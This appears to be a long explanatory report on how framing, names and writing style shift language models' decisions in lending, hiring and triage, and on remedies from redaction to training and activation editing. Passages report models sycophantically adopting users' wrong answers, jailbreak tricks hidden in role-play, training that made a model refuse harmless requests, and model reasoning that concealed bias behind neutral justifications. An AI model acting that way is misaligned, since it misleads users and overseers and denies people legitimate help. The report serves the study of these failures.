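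The phrasing and choice of scenarios may matter too. On the 32 conversational scenarios, Gemini's recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions only 14.1% of the time. GPT-5's figure may include random variation. Zhang and colleagues reran three models, but GPT-5 was not one of them. They list its temperature as 0, but judging by the error message quoted earlier, GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

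Two other studies suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of wording but doesn't always remove it. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the share of models choosing B rose from 5% under one description to 81% under the other when models answered without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25% when they reasoned first. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

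In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) asked six older models to compare two people's totals in simple arithmetic problems. Including the word "more", "less" or "equal" in the prompt pushed the models towards that answer even when it was wrong. Letting them reason freely before answering reduced the errors.

A direct test would add exact amounts to the FrameBench-HPS scenarios and run both versions on the same reasoning models. If the wording no longer changed the decisions once the amounts were added, a lender could reduce the problem by giving the model complete figures and a rule for weighing them. Until someone runs that test, a lender should not assume that a reasoning model will ignore how a file states the odds.

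### How people compare

People are also inconsistent, though usually less so than in Tversky and Kahneman's original study, where the share choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. In 2014, the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. If people choose each option about equally often overall, this corresponds to a gap of about 27 percentage points.

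Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 1998 analysis in which Anton Kühberger combined many framing experiments and found a reliable effect whose size depended on the design of the task. In their own experiment with 198 students, when the students decided after opening at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, a difference of 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30). There was no clear difference when they decided after opening more cards.

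The students' results are hard to interpret because every student saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains, then the storm and the wildfire described as losses. The topic or the order could have caused the 19-point difference. The students also chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have differed in other ways from those who read less.

With no cards, five of the six models had gaps of 41 to 79 points, well above the Many Labs result. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a gap of 27 points, about the same as that result. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that models without reasoning are more consistent than people.

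Ge and colleagues also tested 360 people and concluded that gain and loss wording affected them much less than it affected conversational models. However, a group gets a perfect consistency score on their measure if half of it chooses the gamble under each wording, even if everyone answered at random. The people's choices between losses were close to random when the prompt stated the odds directly, so part of their apparent consistency may come from the measure.

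Loan officers differ in their attitudes to risk, so the same wording may sway some and not others. Repeated runs of one model share the same tendencies, so a small change in wording can change nearly all of their decisions at once. If a lender replaces many officers with one model, wording may therefore affect every applicant's decision in the same way, even if the average effect is no larger than before.

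## Changing the input before the model decides

A lender that buys a model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the input and how many times it runs the model. Deleting names is easy, but other clues to a person's group often remain. Rewriting every file in one style nearly closed two group gaps in one system but reversed two in another. Stating odds in a standard sentence removes the effect of gain and loss wording almost by design. Averaging over several wordings steadies a model's scores more than its decisions. Telling the model to ignore a detail is unreliable.

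The table compares the costs. A call is one request to a model, and deciding on an untouched file takes one.

| Remedy | What happens | Calls per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software deletes names and labels | 1 |
| One standard style | A model rewrites the text, then a model decides | 2 |
| Extraction | A model fills in a form, then fixed rules decide | 1 |
| Odds in both directions | Software replaces the sentence about odds | 1 |
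| Three standard styles | A model writes three versions and decides on each | 6 |
| Opposite wording and revision | The model answers, rewords the question, writes guidance and revises its answer | 4 |
| Instruction | The prompt tells the model to ignore a detail | 1 |
| Blinded copy | The model sends a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself and reads the reply | 3 |

### Removing names and labels

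Software that removes identifying details from a CV can miss some of them, including names. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. The tool is designed to delete names, contact details, birth dates and identity numbers before scoring. On 300 invented CVs, it removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It also missed names with a middle initial, leaving "Ada K. Lovelace" intact. Fixing this fault raised the share of surnames removed from 92.3% to 96.6%.

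Names barely affected this tool's scores. Swapping in names associated with different genders and ethnic groups moved a CV's score by about 0.6 points out of 100, compared with 0.5 for changing the phone number. An employer should make this comparison before relying on redaction, because deleting names can only reduce a gap in scores if the names help cause it.

Redaction also needs a rule for deciding which details are relevant. The CV tool keeps university names because they may be relevant to the job. In triage, deleting a patient's sex from a file about sudden abdominal pain could hide a possible pregnancy.

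Indirect clues are harder to remove. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypically linked to men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested identified the intended ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false identifications lower the score.

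Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but it needed several clues together to identify gender. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with only languages, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with volunteering and hobbies as well. Deleting the languages would remove a strong clue to ethnicity but also hide a skill that some jobs require.

Deleting the language field from a résumé might not be enough to hide an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave all 620 of its résumés the same language line, "English", and varied only a short passage about community activities and interests. Models still identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 75.7% of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit. With faint clues, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Software can delete a language field by rule,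 but these clues are in ordinary sentences that may also describe useful experience.

A model that can guess someone's background does not necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao had models score the résumés for suitability, any effect of background common to the models was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues, however, found that résumés suggesting Chinese men most often ranked highest and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants usually ranked lowest. But in one of their two tests, they counted how often each group got the top score for a job, which can make a tiny difference look large because a single point can decide which résumé comes top. Neither study can show how an employer's own system treats its redacted files, so the employer should run paired tests with indirect clues on those files.

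### Rewriting every file in one style

Redaction doesn't change spelling, grammar or tone. In an experiment with hypotheses registered in advance, Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 versions of 500 consumer complaints in plain, polite English, with events in chronological order and every fact preserved. GPT-4o-mini and Jev, the system that returns probabilities, then assessed the rewritten complaints.

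The table shows average gaps on a scale where no action counts as 0, a correction without payment as 1 and a payment as 2. A positive gap favours the first group.

| System and comparison | Original styles | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college and high-school styles | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high- and low-class styles | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, older and younger styles | +0.015 | −0.012 |
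| Jev, college and high-school styles | +0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its class gap by 87%. For payments alone, the class gap fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. The models' decisions still depended on the facts after the rewriting. The difference in outcomes between complaints with a documented bank error and those where the customer was at fault was 99% of its original size for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev.

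Jev's reversed gaps show why the rewriting needs its own paired test. The rewritten texts still carried traces of the old styles. The writer's supposed background explained 72% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of a complaint before rewriting and 32% afterwards.

Individual decisions did not become more stable. The average difference between the outcomes of two versions of the same complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, a change within the margin of error, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Priest suggests this is because a standardising rewrite is itself a paraphrase. Two differently worded complaints become two plain complaints whose wording still differs, so an unstable model can still treat them differently.

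Each rewrite used about 390 tokens of input and 220 of output, roughly as much as the decision itself. At least one of two independent auditors flagged a factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewrites were also less emotional, which could hide signs that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends using them only for the automated decision and keeping the original text for the record and for human reviewers.

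A rewriting model can also add clues that the original did not contain. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models identical job profiles under different names and had them write German résumés. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared could still reliably tell résumés written under men's names from those written under women's, because the models had chosen different gender-neutral synonyms for men and women. Differences between German and Turkish names left much weaker traces.

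Only the names differed, so the writing models must have created these clues. A lender that uses both redaction and rewriting should therefore delete names before the rewriting model sees the file. Deleting the names would not stop the model from reacting to a hobby or another indirect clue.

### Extracting the facts

In *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the model only fills in a form with entries such as credit score and debt ratio, and a program makes the decision by applying fixed rules to those entries. An applicant's name can then affect the decision only by changing what the model enters.

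The study tested nine models on invented cases in ten fields, changing names, the prestige of sources, or whether the wording was positive or negative. Having models fill in forms before deciding reduced the flip rate, which is how often such changes altered the decision, by a median of 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the forms inconsistently. Harmless edits flipped about 5% of decisions when models decided directly, so some of the improvement may come from decisions becoming more stable in general.

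The method worked best where the form left little to interpret. Changes of wording flipped no decisions in the hiring cases, but still flipped 16.3% of those in the education cases. An entry such as "strong" or "weak" academic potential requires a judgement that wording can influence. Someone also has to write the rules and handle cases the rules do not cover. A lender with reliable rules for simple loans may not need a language model to decide them.

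### Stating the odds in both directions

To remove the effect of gain and loss wording, Zhang and colleagues replaced each statement of odds with a sentence that gives the odds of both outcomes. In the loan file, it could read "The chance of full repayment is 92%, and the chance of not repaying in full is 8%." In the 32 conversational scenarios described earlier, the recommendation then changed between the gain and loss versions in 6.7% of comparisons, down from 34.2%.

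The 6.7% is close to the 7.1% rate at which two runs of the same conversational prompt had differed. This is expected, because the method turns both versions into the same text, so the 6.7% also compares two runs of identical prompts. The result shows that the conversion removes the difference, but not that the models became less sensitive to wording. If mentioning success first makes a model more optimistic, it will now be more optimistic for everyone. A lender can check for this by reversing the order of the two halves.

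The conversion is easy when software fills in the line and harder when a person writes "most people in her position pay it back". The two outcomes must also be exact opposites. The opposite of "full repayment" is "not repaying in full", which includes borrowers who repay nearly everything, so writing "default" instead could change the facts.

### Averaging over several framings

If a model's score depends partly on wording, a lender can score several reworded versions of a file and take the average. Suppose it approves applicants who average at least 60. Three versions of one file score 57, 64 and 62, which average 61, so the applicant gets the loan. If the lender had used three other versions that scored 66, 55 and 58, the average would have been 59.7 and it would have rejected the applicant. Individual scores range over 11 points and the averages differ by only 1.3, but that difference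 is enough to change the decision.

Averaging helps most when an applicant is a moderate distance from the cut-off. Suppose wording shifts each score at random, and the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging three versions reduces the standard deviation to 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. The table shows how often two separate assessments of the same applicant would give different decisions.

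| Applicant's typical score | One version each time | Average of three each time |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 49% | 47% |
| 66 | 27% | 8% |
| 75 | 1% | Below 0.1% |

For the applicant at 61, the lender would need about 95 versions to bring this figure down to 10%, assuming the shifts are independent. If one model writes all the versions, they may share patterns that averaging cannot remove.

Priest found a similar pattern with three standard styles (plain, formal and simple). Averaging the outcomes across the three styles reduced the variation between versions of a complaint by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. But when a majority vote across the styles decided who received money, disagreement between versions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Part of the reduction would have occurred even without different styles, because an average of three decisions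 varies less than a single decision.

Averaging over a fixed set of framings gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the loan file scores 64 with the name Emily Walsh and 58 with Lakisha Washington. If the lender always scores both versions and uses the average, both women get 61. As long as the scores do not vary between runs, the names can no longer produce a gap, but other clues in the file still can.

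### Sending disagreements to a person

Instead of averaging, an organisation can refer a case to a person whenever different framings lead to different decisions. The number of referrals depends on how many framings it checks. In Priest's main test, GPT-4o-mini awarded money in some of the 36 styles but not others for 14.6% of complaints, and GPT-5-mini did so for 22.9%. A bank that checked every style would refer all of these unstable cases, but it would need 72 calls for each complaint it checked. Comparing only two random styles would catch about a quarter of them.

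Referral could also affect some groups more than others, for example by delaying their payments. When Priest simulated referring the 20% of cases Jev was least certain about, there was no significant difference between writing styles, though this does not rule one out. Names and wording can influence human reviewers too, so they may need a redacted file with the odds stated in both directions.

### Having the model compare framings

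In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had the model compare the framings itself. The model first answers the question, then rewrites the question with the opposite wording, such as changing "more rational" to "more emotional". It then writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and uses the guideline to revise its first answer.

In tests on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced measured bias by an average of 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92%. The tests used questions about stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark. In these questions, a short story does not contain enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown".

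Asking the model to revise its answer can account for much of the reduction in bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, this alone reduced the bias score for disability from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. The full method also reduced the difference between wordings from 12.3 to 0.2 for disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 for gender.

A model can do well on these questions by answering "unknown" more often, which is little help to a lender that needs a decision. Lim and colleagues therefore also adapted Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions, adding versions in which "no" was the favourable answer. Without DeFrame, Gemma-3-12B favoured non-binary people over men with the positive wording and men over non-binary people with the negative wording. DeFrame reduced both the average bias and the difference between wordings. Both measures are averages, so they do not show how often an individual's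 decision still changes with the wording.

### Telling the model to ignore a detail

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues told models to work out the chances of both outcomes and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of comparisons, much more often than when the prompt stated both chances.

Instructions about race and gender can have a less obvious drawback. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' decisions. They compared each model's answer to a file that stated a person's race and gender with its answer to a blinded file that omitted them. The table gives the average absolute difference in log-odds, so a smaller number means the model came closer to its blinded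 answer.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every intervention moved the answers further from the blinded ones, although most of the differences between groups became smaller. An ordinary paired test could miss this shift. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of approving a loan when the file has no name, 45% when the name is Emily and 50% when it is Lakisha. If an instruction raises both women's chances to 70%, the gap between them disappears, but both are now 30 points away from the blinded answer. A tester should therefore include a version without the identity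 cue.

Asking for reasons is no more dependable. When Tan and colleagues asked models for a short explanation before each decision, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, although some models improved.

Christian and Mazor also let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the original file. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these messages, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them.

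The results were much better when the researchers gave the models the answer from a properly blinded copy. Both models usually adopted it, and no significant differences between groups remained. But in a separate test about disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%).

A lender can avoid both problems by redacting the file with its own software and using the model's answer to the redacted version as the decision. This takes one model call instead of three, and the model cannot overrule that answer after seeing the applicant's name.

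## Training and editing models for invariance

Redaction, rewriting and averaging do not change the model itself. A developer with access to the model's weights and activations can train it to treat equivalent framings alike, or edit its calculations while it runs. In tests, these methods have reduced both the gaps between groups and how often decisions flip between framings, usually with little loss of general ability. But the benefit can shrink on cues that were not in the training, and some methods erase differences that should affect the decision.

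Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far its output is from what the developer wants. To encourage invariance, a developer can add a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the outputs for two versions of a case)

λ (lambda) sets how much the difference adds to the loss. At zero, the penalty has no effect. If λ is very large, the model can reduce the loss most easily by giving every applicant the same answer, whatever their finances.

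### Penalising a difference in scores

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied this idea to software that detects toxic comments in online forums. Their original classifier, a small neural network rather than a large language model, gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

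Their penalty, *counterfactual logit pairing*, compares log-odds:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

In this formula, x is a comment, y is the label that human raters gave it, and x′ is the same comment with a different identity term. The predicted probability that x is toxic is f(x), g(x) is the same prediction in log-odds, and J is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions. The two sentences above have log-odds of 3.9 and −3.9, so with λ = 1 the pair adds 7.8 to the loss. After training with λ = 5, the predicted probability was 14% for both sentences, so the pair added almost nothing.

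Garg and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. *Swapped-case augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged. Blinding replaces every identity term with the same marker. They trained models on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms and keeping 12 others for testing. The table shows the average difference in predicted probability between a comment and its swapped versions, in percentage points.

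| Method | Non-toxic comments, trained terms | Non-toxic comments, new terms | Toxic comments, trained terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| Swapped-case augmentation | 12.7 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Blinding | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

Augmentation barely helped on non-toxic comments, probably because it adds training examples without directly penalising the model for treating the two versions of a comment differently. Logit pairing nearly eliminated the difference for terms used in training, but reduced it by only about a sixth for new terms. An employer that trains a model on one list of names should therefore test it on names not on that list.

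The last column shows that training also shrank differences the classifier should keep. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues tried to preserve such differences by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but with λ = 1 the difference on toxic comments still fell to 2.9 points. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, so it could no longer separate them when the difference mattered.

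The overall measure of accuracy stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 (out of 1) for every method, so it did not show this. Among comments with identity terms, however, logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, swapping the term should have changed the label. Similarly, a hospital that trains a triage model only on pairs where sex is irrelevant could get a model that ignores sex when assessing abdominal pain, where it matters. Its test therefore also needs pairs where sex should change the decision.

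### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

James Chua and colleagues used *bias-augmented consistency training* for language models, whose answers may run to several paragraphs, unlike a classifier's single number. The developer takes a *clean* prompt and adds a cue that the model should ignore, making a *wrapped* version. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on newer models.

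In one experiment, the cue was a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Agreeing with a user for the sake of it is called *sycophancy*. A loan officer's comment in a loan file, such as "I would decline this one", is the same kind of cue if the lender's rule is that only the finances count.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models on their *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model calculates at each layer as it reads. The loss is:

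loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

h(wrapped) is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token when it reads the wrapped prompt. h₀(clean) is the original model's list for the clean prompt, which stays fixed. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The average covers all layers but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token made the model's behaviour unstable.

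Before any training, the researchers tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by copying in its activations from the clean prompt while it read the wrapped one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copied activations. The next table shows how often four models avoided the wrong suggestion before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
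|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The test questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that was not part of the training data, so the effect carried over to new questions. The cue was still a user suggesting an answer, as in training. Accuracy on the ordinary exam questions changed by −2.5 to +1.9 points.

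A second experiment, in which Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests hidden in role-play and other tricks, had a larger side effect. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the tricks' success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that merely look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training on activations had a smaller effect on both tests. The tricks still worked 52.2% of the time, and the model answered 95.2% of the harmless requests. The researchers warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might ignore too much. A lending model could then overlook a relevant remark because it resembles the irrelevant ones, so a developer should run positive controls again after training.

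Consistency training depends on having a clean version of the prompt. Deleting an opinion or a name can produce one, but every covering letter has some style, and neither "92% chance of full repayment" nor "8% chance of not repaying in full" is obviously the clean wording. A developer could choose a standard, such as plain English or stating both probabilities, but would then be training the model to match whatever it decides under that standard.

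The method also assumes that the model answers the clean version well. If a model wrongly declines self-employed applicants when their files have no name, training will teach it to decline them under every name. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they could train a model to be consistently unsafe, and in the experiment on harmful requests they kept only cases where the model had refused the clean version. A lender would need a comparable check on the model's decisions for clean files, such as a review by experienced loan officers.

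*Direct preference optimisation* trains a model to make one of two answers to a prompt more likely relative to the other. According to Demir and colleagues, Hyunji Nam and Dorottya Demszky used it in 2026 to reduce the influence of irrelevant social details, with the model's own reasoning on the prompt without those details as the preferred answer.

Irpan and colleagues tested a similar version that trained the model to prefer the answer to the clean prompt over the answer to the wrapped one. On Gemma 2 2B, it worked better than either kind of consistency training, and the model avoided 72.0% of wrong suggestions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 86.0% to 73.0%. That model already resisted most suggestions, so the training may have pushed it away from many good answers.

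### How training for helpfulness can widen gaps

Developers often train chat models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses by what people tend to prefer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the chat model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

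GRPO never compares responses to different prompts, so it doesn't discourage a model from answering a man and a woman differently. Demir and colleagues found that the reward model can encourage this. They used the Skywork reward model to score identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. Scores were higher when the person was white in 69.0% of the race comparisons and when the person was male in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases.

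The male prompt raised scores by 0.24 points on average. GRPO subtracts the average score, which would cancel a uniform increase, but the increase depended on which prompt the model wrote the response for. Responses written for the male prompt scored 0.38 points higher under that prompt than under the female one, while the difference for responses written for the female prompt was only 0.09. Half of the gap between these figures, about 0.15 points, is a bonus for matching the response to the gender in the prompt. For race, the bonus was about 0.09.

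None of these responses contained words such as "she" or "Black" that would have to change to fit the other prompt, so the bonus must come from less obvious features of the content. Over many rounds of training, the chat model can learn to produce more of those features for each group.

### Matching the rewards of two groups

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO that link the two prompts in a pair. They applied them to pairs labelled invariant.

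| Addition | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Penalises different probabilities for the next token under the two prompts | Also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" and "she" |
| Reward symmetrisation | Scores each response under both prompts, with gendered or racial words swapped, and averages the scores | A response scoring 10 and 2 beats one scoring 5 and 5 |
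| Reward expectation matching | Brings the average rewards for the two prompts closer together | The reward model may use different scales for the two prompts |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping the words | The word swap misses names and indirect clues |

Reward expectation matching tries to minimise:

loss = ½ (μ − μ′)²

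The average reward is μ for responses to one prompt and μ′ for responses to the other. Since GRPO needs a reward for each response, Demir and colleagues turn this loss into an adjustment. For a response to the first prompt:

adjusted reward = standardised reward − α (m − m′)(r − m)

Here r is the response's original reward, m is the average reward for the other responses to the same prompt, m′ is the average reward for the second prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. For responses to the second prompt, the minus sign before α becomes a plus, and the last bracket uses the reward and average for that prompt.

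Take two people asking how to save for a van, one described as a man and the other as a woman. The responses to the man have an average reward of 6 and those to the woman have an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The loss is ½ × 2² = 2. With α = 0.1 and 16 responses per prompt, leaving one response out barely changes the averages, so the adjusted rewards are approximately:

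| Response | Original reward | Standardised reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response to the man | 8 | +1 | 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Worse response to the man | 4 | −1 | −1 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = −0.6 |
| Better response to the woman | 6 | +1 | 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Worse response to the woman | 2 | −1 | −1 − 0.1 × 2 × 2 = −1.4 |

Training still improves the answers to both people, but it now pushes harder to improve the woman's. With these settings, a gap of more than 5 points would make training favour the man's worse responses over his better ones. A developer therefore has to monitor overall quality as well as the gap, because training can close the gap by lowering the higher average.

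The fourth method corrects for a gap caused by the scoring rather than the answers. If the reward model added 2 points to anything written for a man, the two averages in the example would differ even if the advice were equally good. This transformed method changes "he" to "she" in the man's responses and scores both sets under the woman's prompt, then does the reverse under the man's prompt. The extra 2 points then apply to both sets and cancel out.

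### Slower growth of bias

To test the four methods, Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model not yet trained to act as an assistant. They first trained it on 10,000 conversations that did not mention any person, to minimize group bias. They then trained five versions of the resulting model for 1,000 steps each, one with ordinary GRPO and four that each added one of the methods. They repeated the process so that every pair in their data was used once to test models that had not trained on it.

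Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but more biased. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and visas, and was the least accurate on questions that call for equal treatment. All four additions reached a similar level of general quality on prompts that don't mention a person, so invariance reduced helpfulness only slightly, as measured by the reward model.

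The additions slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. For example, the model trained with reward expectation matching ended with a far larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model. However, the starting model is a hard baseline to match, because it was even-handed but not very helpful.

Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly when the model wrote freely. In one pair of prompts, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model advised the white user to diversify their income and consult a financial adviser, and pointed the Black user to workshops run by Black-led institutions and churches. The two answers began similarly but grew less alike as they went on. A lender that needs only "yes" or "no" might reasonably choose response matching, but if the model also writes to applicants, the lender should test the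 letters separately.

Three language models judged whether the free-text answers gave both groups the same advice, used the same tone and assumed the same ability, and whether they included unrequested remarks about race or gender. The transformed method scored best. Agreement between the judges was only fair after correcting for chance, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, so small differences between methods mean little.

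All the training pairs contrasted Black people with white people or women with men, mostly through explicit descriptions. The published DiscrimEval figures also use explicit descriptions, so they do not show whether the benefit extends to names, and they are averages rather than flip rates.

Real training includes cases where group membership matters, so Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of invariant pairs and pairs where the group matters. They applied two of the additions, reward symmetrisation and the transformed method, only to the invariant pairs. On prompts where the group matters, answers got worse during training with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting quality with either addition. But models trained with the transformed method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required different treatment. The DiscrimEval gap also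 grew to the same level as under ordinary GRPO, so the benefit for yes-or-no decisions disappeared.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Editing a model's activations while it runs avoids retraining. Karvonen and Marks (2025) turned to this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that instructions not to discriminate were unreliable. Such an instruction kept bias low in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet when the hiring prompts were simple, but it failed once the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name, location and culture. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

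With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias because it justified the decisions in neutral-sounding terms. The instruction about the top 10% may matter because a stricter cut-off can leave more good candidates near the borderline.

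Their remedy, *affine concept editing*, relies on the finding that models often represent a concept such as gender as a direction among their activations. It has four steps at each layer:

1. Run the model on prompts about two groups, such as White and Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
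3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real file, move its activations along u until they reach b.

The last step amounts to:

v_new = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is the original list of activations and v · u is its position along the direction. If the White average is at 3 and the Black average is at −1, the midpoint is 1. One applicant's file at 2.6 and another's at −0.4 both move to 1, and nothing else about them changes. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

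On the open models the researchers could edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than half a percent for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3 models. In settings that were already unbiased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

This method transferred better than logit pairing did. The directions came from short invented decisions but worked on real résumés. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown University. Colleges can also signal prestige and region, but neutralising the race direction reduced the gap, which suggests that race accounted for a large part of it.

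The edit applies even to files where sex or race is relevant, so a hospital would have to decide for each file whether to switch it on. An employer whose rule forbids any use of race or sex would lose less by leaving it on for every file. But the employer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not normally provide.

### Steering predictions from tables

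A different edit adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested this on TabPFN in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. TabPFN has the same basic design as a language model but predicts from rows of a table instead of text, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

They used two datasets, one for predicting urinary infections in young children and one for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. For each person, they compared the model's activations for the original record with those for a version with a different race. The difference gave a direction, and they added a multiple of it to push the model away from using race.

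They made the second version of each record in two ways. One changed only the recorded race, much like a name swap. In the other, a language model also changed any details it identified as affected by race, which is closer to the comparison behind counterfactual fairness. The table shows results at one steering strength. The effect of race is the average absolute difference in predicted probability between the two versions.

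| Source of the direction | Tested on | Change in effect of race (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race only | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infections, race only | Reoffending | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, race only | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Reoffending, race only | Reoffending | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Infections, linked details too | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
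| Infections, linked details too | Reoffending | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, linked details too | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |
| Reoffending, linked details too | Reoffending | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

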